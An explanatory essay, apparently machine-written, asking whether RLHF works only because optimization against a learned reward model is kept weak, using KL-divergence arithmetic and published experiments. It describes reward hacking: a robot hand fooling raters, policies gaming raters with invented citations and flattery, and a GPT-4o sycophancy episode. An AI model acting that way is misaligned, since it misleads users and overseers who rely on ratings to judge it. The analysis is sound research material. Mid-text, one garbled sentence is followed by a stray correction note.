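# Whether RLHF works only because optimization against the reward model is kept weak

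## The claim and the training method it concerns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it to turn a network that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known assistant trained this way. A second network, the reward model, learns from the judgements to score any response. Training then shifts the language model toward responses with high scores.

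Assistants trained this way mostly behave well. Some people conclude that the reward model has captured much of what people value. Others hold that RLHF works only because developers never push the language model very far toward high scores. In their view, penalties, short training runs and small samples keep the model's output close to the human-like text it produced before RLHF, where the reward model's errors do little harm.

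### How the training works

RLHF starts with a model that can already respond to prompts tolerably well. To make this model, a developer pretrains a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then usually fine-tunes it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. During RLHF, the network being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities.

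The first step is to collect comparisons. The developer samples two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Raters do this many thousands of times, over many prompts.

The second step turns these choices into a score. No rater ever wrote down a number, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

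$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log P$ over those choices.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so their absolute level is arbitrary. A lead of 5 points already implies a 99.3% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 10 points barely changes that prediction, so the comparisons carry little information about how much better a clearly better response is. Most important for what follows, raters compared only certain kinds of response. The reward model gives a score to any text, including text unlike anything a rater saw, and those scores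 are not based on human judgments of similar text.

In the third step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. This cycle repeats many times, and people never read most of the responses. Developers usually also reduce the score by a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's.

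### Why the score is only a proxy

The score that this process raises is a proxy reward, which can differ from what developers want in at least two ways. The reward model can mispredict what raters would choose, and raters can misjudge what is good for the person who will use the assistant. Lambert adds, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that raters work in a controlled setting, so their choices may not match what users want later. He writes that even an almost perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with the usefulness of the finished assistant.

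The gaps produce different failures. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments from which a language model builds text) because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. No rater would choose such a response, so the reward model's prediction is wrong. But a rater with no time to check citations may well prefer an answer with a detailed but invented one, and in that case a reward model that scores the answer highly has predicted the rater's preference correctly.

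The general principle behind both is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed, in work on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it as a means of control. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In RLHF the regularity is the link between score and quality. It holds fairly well among ordinary responses, because it comes from raters' choices about such responses. But a search for the highest scores favours responses that the reward model overrates as well as those that are better. If the search goes far enough, the errors can come to dominate, and the score then keeps rising while people like the responses less. Researchers call this overoptimization. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same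 task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of the quality that training was meant to improve.

### The argument and its gap

The sceptical case about RLHF's success then runs as follows:

1. Assistants trained with RLHF mostly behave well.
2. Their policies stay near the starting model, because developers limit how hard they optimize.
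3. The reward model is unreliable for responses far from those the starting model would give.
4. So the good behaviour shows that the optimization was mild. It does not show that the reward model contains an accurate model of human values.

These premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. A reward model could be accurate about ordinary responses and badly wrong about strange ones. An assistant's good behaviour would then depend partly on the limits on optimization and partly on what the reward model had learned, and the premises don't establish how much each contributes. They also leave out the starting model's behaviour. A policy that stayed close to a starting model full of insults would keep insulting people, so closeness helps only if the starting model already behaves decently.

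The word "only" hides a further difficulty, because it can mean three things that need different evidence.

The claim could mean that the limits are necessary, and that RLHF would stop producing good assistants without them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said this in August 2024 (quoted in Willison 2024). "You can't even run RLHF for too long", he wrote, because the model quickly learns to respond in ways that game the reward model. He contrasted this with games, where winning is the actual objective rather than a proxy for it. Karpathy was reporting as a practitioner and gave no measurements. Lambert also takes this view, and argues that RLHF "can never fully solve" overoptimization because a learned reward is a soft signal.

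If a developer removed the limits and pushed the proxy reward as high as it would go, and people still liked the responses at least as much as those from milder training, the limits would be unnecessary for that reward model. They might still be necessary for a worse one, so any claim that they are necessary is about how far developers can optimize against a particular reward model before people like the responses less.

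A stronger claim is that the limits are sufficient, meaning that they are enough to stop the reward model's errors from doing serious harm. Hardly anyone could mean that a policy kept close to the starting model will behave well whatever the reward model has learned. If a developer reversed every rater's choice before fitting the reward model, the policy would move toward the worse responses, even if only slightly. Seriously bad behaviour in a policy that had barely changed from the starting model would be evidence against the claim. So would two reward models that produced a good assistant and a bad one under the same limit on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also found, on theoretical grounds, that KL regularization alone cannot explain RLHF's success.

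The last claim is that the success of assistants is no evidence about whether the reward model learned human values. An observation supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis makes it more likely. If accurate and inaccurate reward models would have yielded equally good assistants under the limits in use, then we cannot infer from good assistants which kind we have. This depends on something like sufficiency and does not follow from necessity, though people often move straight from "RLHF breaks when you push it" to "the reward model learned nothing real". A reward model could be accurate for the outputs reached under weak optimization and wrong about those beyond them. RLHF would then need the limits to work, but its success would still be some evidence that the reward model is accurate within them.

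Testing the claim means looking for a contribution from the reward model that the starting model and the limits on optimization cannot explain, such as reliably picking the better of two responses on subjects the raters never covered. Lambert reports that learning from preferences alone improves mathematical reasoning and coding, which would be odd if the reward model supplied no information, though these skills are quite different from values. Even a clear success of this kind would support the reward model's accuracy only over the range of responses the policy explored. Karpathy's description of the reward model as "just a vibe check" is compatible with that, since a statistical summary of what raters like can be quite good for ordinary responses but worthless as a target for unlimited optimization.

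### The dispute over closeness

One of the better-known arguments about whether the limits are sufficient is a fictional dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), which Zack M. Davis published on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Its characters are Simplicia, who finds current training methods encouraging, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster. The exchange about KL divergence is in the comments below the post, where Davis continued to write Simplicia and the alignment researcher John Wentworth took over Doomimir. Wentworth noted that he was "channeling the character" and would not necessarily say all of it himself, and Davis has said that Simplicia does not speak for anyone in particular.

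The two characters first discuss a 2017 experiment in which a robot hand was trained on human judgments to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Doomimir takes this as an early case of a system exploiting its raters' mistakes. Simplicia replies that the robot's policy learned everything from scratch by reinforcement learning alone, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining. RLHF then adjusts the model a little, with a KL penalty to keep it near a baseline she regards as safe. She therefore expects some flattery of raters, but not threats or bribes, which "would have a large KL divergence from the policy you started with".

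Doomimir first argues that the appeal to KL divergence sounds mathematical but isn't. He will grant Simplicia whatever parts of her argument she can derive from bounds on KL divergence, but says she has derived none so far. Second, he argues that pretraining weakens her case, because raters' mistakes follow simple patterns that a network trained on the internet can learn more easily than one starting from scratch. He also thinks that threats and bribes are the wrong thing to worry about, since they are poor ways to get a high rating. Tricks that the rater never notices work better, such as citing sources that nobody checks or repeating falsehoods that the raters themselves believe.

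Another comment in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, also in Doomimir's voice, explains why a KL penalty might miss such things. The divergence becomes very large when the policy favours text the starting model would almost never produce, but stays modest when the policy produces more of something the starting model already produced occasionally. Web text is full of threats and promises, so even Simplicia's example may diverge less from the starting model than she supposes.

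This seems to me-free reading of KL divergence cuts both ways.

[Correction: the one-line paragraph above is garbled; delete it together with this note. The section continues below.]

The asymmetry helps Simplicia in some cases and Doomimir in others. Strings of repeated rare tokens are very improbable under the starting model, so a KL penalty should suppress them. Invented citations and flattery look like ordinary text, and a policy can produce more of both without moving far from the starting model. If that is right, staying close to the starting model protects better against the reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer than against the raters' own mistakes. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o after which the model affirmed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. The episode would count against sufficiency if the updated policy had stayed close to its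 starting model, but we can't tell whether it did without a figure for its KL divergence.

Doomimir's claim about pretraining has weaker support. Wentworth mainly reports hearing from people who work with RLHF that larger models exploit raters' mistakes more, and Simplicia asks for details. Another commenter objects that the claim means little without numbers, because pretraining may make exploitation easier without doing so by enough to outweigh the fact that current systems mostly work. The sequel, *The Standard Analogy* (Davis 2024), does not supply the numbers. The empirical evidence Doomimir promised is the evolution of human intelligence, and Simplicia complains that she had hoped for results about trained networks.

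She does have one such result, from a summarization experiment in which human raters liked the summaries more, and then less, as the KL penalty grew weaker. Doomimir accepts the result but objects to the use of human ratings as the measure, because they cannot reveal where human ratings are wrong and so will miss the failures he has in mind. The same doubt applies to the observation that assistants behave well, which also rests largely on people's impressions. Wentworth suggests measuring the outcome with something better than the labels used in training, for instance by using a weak model as the rater on questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

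## How optimization against a reward model is limited and measured

How much protection a KL penalty offers depends on what a policy can do while its divergence from the starting model stays small. Most of this is arithmetic. For a prompt $x$, the KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the starting model $\pi_0$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

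For each response sampled from the policy, we can divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model. The KL is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. An unchanged policy has a KL of 0. If a policy gives only responses from some subset that the starting model produced with total probability $p$, in the same proportions as before, every ratio is $1/p$ and the KL is $-\log p$. Keeping only the better half of the starting model's responses therefore gives a KL of 0.69 nats, and keeping only the best thousandth gives 6.9.

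### The KL penalty and its optimum

Developers who use a KL penalty train the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ determines how much extra reward a departure from the starting model must bring to be worthwhile. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Fix the prompt, treat the probability of each response as a variable, and add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to 1. At the optimum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

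$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every response, $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must equal $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The optimum is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score, then normalized. Adding a constant to every score changes only the normalizer $Z$, so the absolute level of a reward model's scores, which is arbitrary, doesn't affect the optimum.

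An identity in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) confirms that no other policy does better:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and KL divergence is never negative, so any policy falls short of the best value by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. Actual training adjusts a finite network on a finite sample of responses and usually moves the policy only part of the way to $\pi^*$.

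The Bradley-Terry formula gives $\beta$ a fairly concrete meaning. Under that formula, $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$ is the predicted odds that a rater prefers response $A$ to response $B$. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving $A$ rather than $B$ by exactly those predicted odds. At $\beta = 0.5$ it multiplies by their square, and at $\beta = 0.1$ by their tenth power. (This assumes that the developer has not rescaled the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so coefficients from two projects are not comparable unless the rewards have the same scale.)

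The exponential is also very sensitive to the size of large leads, which raters' comparisons barely constrain. At $\beta = 1$, a lead of 5 points multiplies the odds by 148, and a lead of 10 points multiplies them by about 22,000.

A developer can instead set a KL budget and maximize reward within it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, notes that the solution has the same form, with the coefficient chosen so that the KL equals the budget. With a fixed $\beta$, a reward model that gives more extreme scores produces a policy further from the starting model, whereas a budget holds the distance constant.

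### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, so at $\beta = 1$ the posterior is the starting model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Training is then a form of variational inference, a search among the distributions a network can represent for one close to the posterior.

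They use this to explain why the objective needs a penalty. Expected reward alone is highest when the policy always gives the top-scoring response (or chooses among several if they tie), and $\pi^*$ approaches such a policy as $\beta$ falls toward zero. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Someone who asks for a poem ten times probably doesn't want the same poem each time, however good it is. They concede that for a task such as translation a user may care only about the best output, but argue that a full distribution is still useful there, for instance as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

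When a policy deteriorates after a developer removes the penalty, some of the damage may be a loss of variety that would have occurred even with a perfect reward model. The deterioration therefore supports the sceptical argument only if there is evidence that the responses got worse, not just more similar.

A KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL term only counteracts, so developers have to tune its coefficient $\beta$ carefully. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, including a small $\beta$, the optimal policy is itself concentrated on a narrow range of outputs. A policy that collapses under a small $\beta$ may therefore have optimized its objective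 correctly.

Korbak and colleagues go further and credit RLHF's success to divergence minimization rather than reward maximization. They argue that reinforcement learning without a KL term degenerates, while methods that move a model toward a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. The reward model still matters in this account, because the target is $\pi^*$ and the reward determines how $\pi^*$ differs from the starting model. With a constant reward, $\pi^*$ would be the starting model.

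The Bayesian reading also does not make the reward trustworthy. If the reward model overrates a response, the likelihood includes false evidence for it, and the posterior gives that response too much probability. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as counting the evidence twice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choices such as the coefficient.

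### A worked example

Suppose the starting model has three possible responses to a prompt. It gives a plain answer with probability 0.9, a good answer with probability 0.09999, and an exploit, meaning a bad response that the reward model overrates, with probability 0.00001. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −5. The reward model is therefore right about the two common responses and badly wrong about the rare one. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives these results:

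| Policy | Plain | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 10% | 0.001% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 76.7% | 23.2% | 0.13% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| β = 0.7 | 67.7% | 31.4% | 0.95% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| β = 0.5 | 48.4% | 39.7% | 11.8% | 0.99 | −0.19 | 1.4 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.02% | 0.11% | 99.9% | 4.99 | −4.99 | 11.5 |

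At $\beta = 1$, the policy gives the good answer more than twice as often as the starting model, and the exploit remains too rare to matter much. True reward peaks at about 0.27, near $\beta = 0.7$. At $\beta = 0.5$, true reward is lower than it was before training, although the proxy reward has risen almost tenfold.

The change comes quickly because the reweighting multiplies the exploit's odds against the plain answer by an exponential factor, $e^{5/\beta}$. This factor is 148 at $\beta = 1$, about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.25$. The odds under the starting model were 90,000 to 1 in favour of the plain answer, so the exploit becomes more common once the factor passes 90,000.

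In this example, the policy would be terrible without the KL penalty, so the limit is necessary. But the improvement at $\beta = 1$ comes from the reward model correctly ranking the good answer above the plain one, which no limit on KL could have supplied. The numbers are invented, so the example doesn't show how common exploits are in practice or how much reward models overrate them.

### Best-of-n sampling

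Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the language model. A developer draws $n$ responses from the starting model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger $n$ means stronger optimization against the reward model.

Its KL divergence has a simple formula. Rank all possible responses by score, and let $u$ be the share of the starting model's probability that lies at or below a given response. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

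$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 1.8 nats for $n = 16$, 3.2 for $n = 64$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$. Except at small $n$, each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* concludes from this logarithmic growth that best-of-n is suitable only for a small amount of optimization, and that going further usually takes reinforcement learning.

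The calculation assumes that the score is continuous, with no ties, and that no single response has a noticeable probability. Many papers used the formula as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that $n$ draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for answers to a yes-or-no question.

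Unlike the KL penalty, best-of-n limits the increase in any response's probability to a factor of $n$, because the response has to turn up among the $n$ draws. It also uses only the order of the scores, so an exploit with a proxy reward of 500 is no more dangerous than one with a reward of 5.

In the three-response example, best-of-16 gives the good answer 81% of the time and the exploit 0.016% of the time, for a mean true reward of 0.81. Its KL is 1.4 nats (the formula's upper bound is 1.8). The penalized policy at $\beta = 0.5$ has the same KL, but its mean true reward is −0.19. The penalized policy also does worse at equal proxy reward, since its true reward is near zero when its proxy reward is about 0.8. Best-of-n also fails when $n$ is large enough. At $n = 60{,}000$, it gives the exploit 45% of the time, and its mean true reward is −1.7.

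Two policies at the same KL can therefore differ enormously in quality. The example exaggerates this by including one grossly overrated response, but the problem also occurs in trained models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized against the same kind of reward model with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n. They found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL, both to improve the responses and to overoptimize. They advise against using KL to compare methods because some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either proxy or gold reward, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. Within a single method, they found clean and predictable trends with KL, so it remains useful for tracking one kind of training.

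### Early stopping and PPO's step limit

A developer can also leave out the penalty and end training while the proxy reward is still rising. Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies with no KL penalty, and the KL from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If that pattern holds, stopping after half the steps leaves about a quarter of the KL. Early stopping and a KL penalty may have similar effects, since in those experiments the penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping would. The developer needs something other than the proxy reward to choose the stopping point, such as a KL limit or a fresh round of human ratings, because the proxy reward doesn't show when optimization has gone too far.

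Training with no KL penalty can still limit the size of each update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues used, works in rounds. The current policy generates a batch of responses, and the algorithm then adjusts the network several times on that batch. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's probability under the adjusted policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. With a clipping range of 0.2, if the outcome was better than expected, the objective stops rewarding increases in the token's probability once the ratio reaches 1.2. If the outcome was worse than expected, it stops rewarding decreases once the ratio reaches 0.8.

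*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes clipping as removing the incentive to move the ratio outside this interval. The ratio can still leave the interval, because adjustments made for other tokens change the same network weights. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that clipping is neither a hard limit on the update nor a safety guarantee.

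More importantly, PPO's clipping limits each round's change from a recent policy rather than from the starting model, so small changes can accumulate. Even if no round raised a token's probability by more than 20%, 76 rounds could multiply it by a million. Gao and colleagues note that clipping makes KL from the starting model grow much more slowly than it otherwise would, and that this indirect restraint seemed to produce less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain. But clipping does not stop the drift, so a developer who relies on it alone still has to decide when to stop training.

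### Reading a KL figure

KL figures are easy to misread because they can be either totals for a whole response or averages per token. The total is the sum of the contributions from each token position, so 10 nats is 0.2 nats per token for a 50-token answer and 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer. If a reported KL of 0.05 is a total, the policy has hardly changed, but a per-token average of 0.05 would add up to 50 nats over a 1,000-token answer.

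The sum also weights different kinds of change very unequally. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if a policy deviates at a constant share of positions, its KL grows at least in proportion to length. A slight change of style that adds 0.05 nats per token adds 25 nats over 500 tokens. A policy could instead make one different decision near the beginning, such as opening with a phrase that commits it to a false claim, and then continue just as the starting model would after that opening. Raising the probability of the opening from 1% to 99% adds 4.5 nats, however long the answer is. A KL penalty would therefore penalize the harmless change of style far more than the false claim.

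The KL penalty can also fail because of how it is implemented. A large language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute the KL exactly, so training code estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examined common ways of doing this. The most direct estimator is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the sampled tokens. If the code subtracts this from the reward, training pushes the model back toward the starting model correctly on average. If the code instead adds it to the loss (the function that training minimizes) and differentiates it directly, the push averages to zero, because probabilities must sum to 1 and the increases and decreases in log probability therefore cancel on average. So a developer could set a large $\beta$ this way and get no systematic restraint.

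A different KL estimator in the loss, popularized by the algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), does restrain the policy, but its gradient is biased and doesn't optimize the intended objective. Shah and colleagues tested the estimators by training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training with the direct estimator was stable when it was in the reward and often unstable when it was in the loss, while training with the GRPO version was stable despite its bias. These runs used verifiable rewards, which come from checking the answer rather than from a learned reward model, so they provide no evidence about overoptimization. They do show that $\beta$ alone doesn't reliably indicate how strongly a policy was restrained, and that measuring the KL after training is safer.

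### What ten nats permit

OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. To see how much a policy can change within that distance, take any behaviour that the starting model shows with probability $p$, and suppose that the policy shows it with probability $q$. The smallest KL that allows this is

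$$q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which the policy achieves by scaling up every response that contains the behaviour by one factor and scaling down all the others by another. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, 1 nat is enough to raise the probability to nearly 10%. With 5 nats it can reach 41%, and with 10 nats about 76%, or three in four. Making the behaviour certain takes 13.8 nats.

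If the starting model threatens people in one response in a million, a policy that does so in most of its responses can have a KL divergence of only 10 nats from it. This mostly supports Doomimir, who was right to ask for a derivation of Simplicia's claim that threats and bribes would need a large KL divergence.

The calculation shows what a KL budget allows, not what training will produce. The policy moves toward threats only if the reward model scores them highly. Reinforcement learning must also sample a behaviour before it can reinforce it. In 100,000 sampled responses, a one-in-a-million behaviour has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The formula for the optimum $\pi^*$ accounts for every possible response, including those that training never samples, so it omits the restraint that finite sampling imposes. How much this restraint helps is unclear, because a policy can approach a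 rare behaviour through more common versions of it, each of which makes the next more likely.

Against text that is really foreign to the starting model, the same budget is strict. A string of 100 unrelated tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, has a log probability of about −1,150. A policy within 10 nats of the starting model could produce that string in fewer than 1% of its responses. (Repeating one rare token costs less, because language models soon come to predict the repetition.)

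Developers often measure KL as an average over prompts, so a policy could pass a KL check while behaving in a completely new way on one unusual subject. For example, an average of 1 nat could come from 100 nats on 1% of prompts and no change on the rest.

Whether 10 nats counts as weak optimization depends on the comparison. If the starting model's uncertainty averages 1 nat per token, a policy that always gave the same typical 500-token response would be about 500 nats from the starting model. 10 nats is small by comparison, and the sceptic is right that RLHF at this distance stops far short of maximizing the proxy reward. But 10 nats is more than enough to change what an assistant does. A policy at that distance could behave like the starting model with a slightly different style, or it could do something on most prompts that the starting model almost never did. Both policies would have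 the same KL divergence, and which one a developer gets depends largely on what the reward model scores highly.

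## What the reward model contributes when optimization is limited

If closeness to human-like text explained RLHF's success, what the reward model had learned should matter little. A programming mistake at OpenAI came close to testing this. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book excerpts cheerfully. Raters saw four continuations of each excerpt and chose the most positive and happy one. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used a KL penalty to keep the policy near a starting model they had fine-tuned on books.

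### The sign error

While reorganizing their code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this alone would normally have made the output incoherent, but "the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty".

That sentence is easy to misread, because the bug probably reversed the KL term twice. Ziegler and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward model's score $r$ and train on the result. Reversing only that combined reward would turn the penalty into a bonus for moving away from the starting model, and the output would probably have been gibberish. But the team reports that training still pulled the policy toward natural language. This makes sense if the bug also reversed the penalty's own sign, turning it back into a penalty. Only $r$ then has the wrong sign, so in the formula for the optimal policy, $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes $e^{-r/\beta}$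 and everything else is unchanged.

Raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, so the reward model scored such text near the bottom of its scale. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished. They found it remarkable that the output was "not gibberish but maximally bad".

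Human-like text includes a lot of bad text, and a KL penalty does not distinguish it from the good. In their ordinary runs on this task, Ziegler and colleagues held the KL at 10 nats, which is enough for a policy to always produce a kind of continuation that the starting model produces only about once in 22,000 tries. They report no KL for the faulty run, which was unplanned and happened only once. Still, the accident suggests that the reward model had learned something real. If its scores had been noise, the reversed scores would also have been noise, and nothing in them would have pushed the policy toward exactly what the raters had been told to reject.

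### Gains inside small budgets

With the signs right, the same method produced continuations that raters clearly preferred. Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model on 5,000 human choices and compared the resulting policy with the starting model on 1,024 excerpts, taking the majority view of three raters on each. The policy won 88% of the time for cheerfulness, and 86% for a second task that asked for vivid description, where they held the KL at 6 nats. (The continuations were only about 24 tokens long, so 10 nats was roughly 0.4 per token, which is a lot.)

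They also trained a policy to write cheerful text using a different reward, a classifier that predicted whether an Amazon review was positive. Raters preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of cases. The set-up suggests, but the paper doesn't state, that both policies were about equally far from the starting model. If they were, the difference came from what each reward measured.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) provides a cleaner test. The researchers taught GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, first by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers and used it for best-of-64 sampling. This method only selects among answers the starting model wrote, so it can't make any single answer less human-like. Raters preferred the selected answer to a single answer from the starting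 model 68% of the time, at a KL divergence from that model of at most 3.2 nats. If the reward model's scores were random, selecting the top answer would be the same as drawing one at random, and raters would have preferred it half the time.

The reward model helps, but much less than a perfect selector would. If raters were perfectly consistent and the reward model ranked answers exactly as they did, the best of 64 would beat a fresh draw 64 times in 65, or about 98% of the time. The actual figure of 68% is lower partly because raters are inconsistent and partly because the reward model makes errors, but that figure alone doesn't show how much each matters.

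Reinforcement learning against the same reward model did worse. Nakano and colleagues stopped it at about 12 nats, and raters preferred the result to the starting model only 58% of the time. One possible reason they give is that the reward model was trained mainly on answers from the starting model and best-of-n, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. They had also tuned the starting model carefully, which closed much of the initial gap between it and the reinforcement-learning policy. This tuning used reward model scores as well as human evaluations, so the starting model already had some of the benefit of the reward model.

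*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known measurement, which is for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, trained a reward model on raters' rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and then used PPO with a KL penalty. Raters preferred the result to the model trained only on demonstrations 73.4% of the time (±2 points). The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had not used in training, and raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The paper's more famous figure, an 85% preference over the original GPT-3, overstates the reward model's contribution because it includes the effect of the demonstrations.

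| Compared with its starting model | Limit on optimization | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerfulness | 10 nats | 88% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, description | 6 nats | 86% |
| Nakano and colleagues, best-of-64 | at most 3.2 nats | 68% |
| Nakano and colleagues, reinforcement learning | about 12 nats | 58% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | KL penalty | 73.4% |

All of these results come from older models far weaker than current ones. They show that a reward model can contribute a good deal when optimization against it is tightly limited, but we can't infer from them how much of a current assistant's behaviour comes from a reward model.

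### The case that RLHF adds little

*LIMA* (2023) provides the first opposing evidence. It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. To test this, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and responses, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In 65% of comparisons on 300 test prompts, raters judged its responses at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

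Raters judged the new model, which was trained without a reward model, at least as good as GPT-4 in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4 in the other 57%. So a developer can get a respectable assistant without a reward model. The experiment did not test whether adding one to the same model would help, and the comparison with GPT-4 does not show this either, because the two models also differed in their pretraining.

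People's judgments of quality still guided the training, through the choice of the 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took 400 of them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using only top answers that readers' votes had given a score of at least 10. They wrote others themselves in a consistent, helpful style. In a test with a smaller model, responses scored half a point lower on a six-point scale after fine-tuning on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers with no filters for quality or style than after training on filtered answers.

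Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and changed no weights. They took responses from the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on demonstrations and then with RLHF, and checked how highly the pretrained version ranked each token. The chat model's token was the pretrained model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The largest differences were often in words related to style or safety, such as "However" and "cannot".

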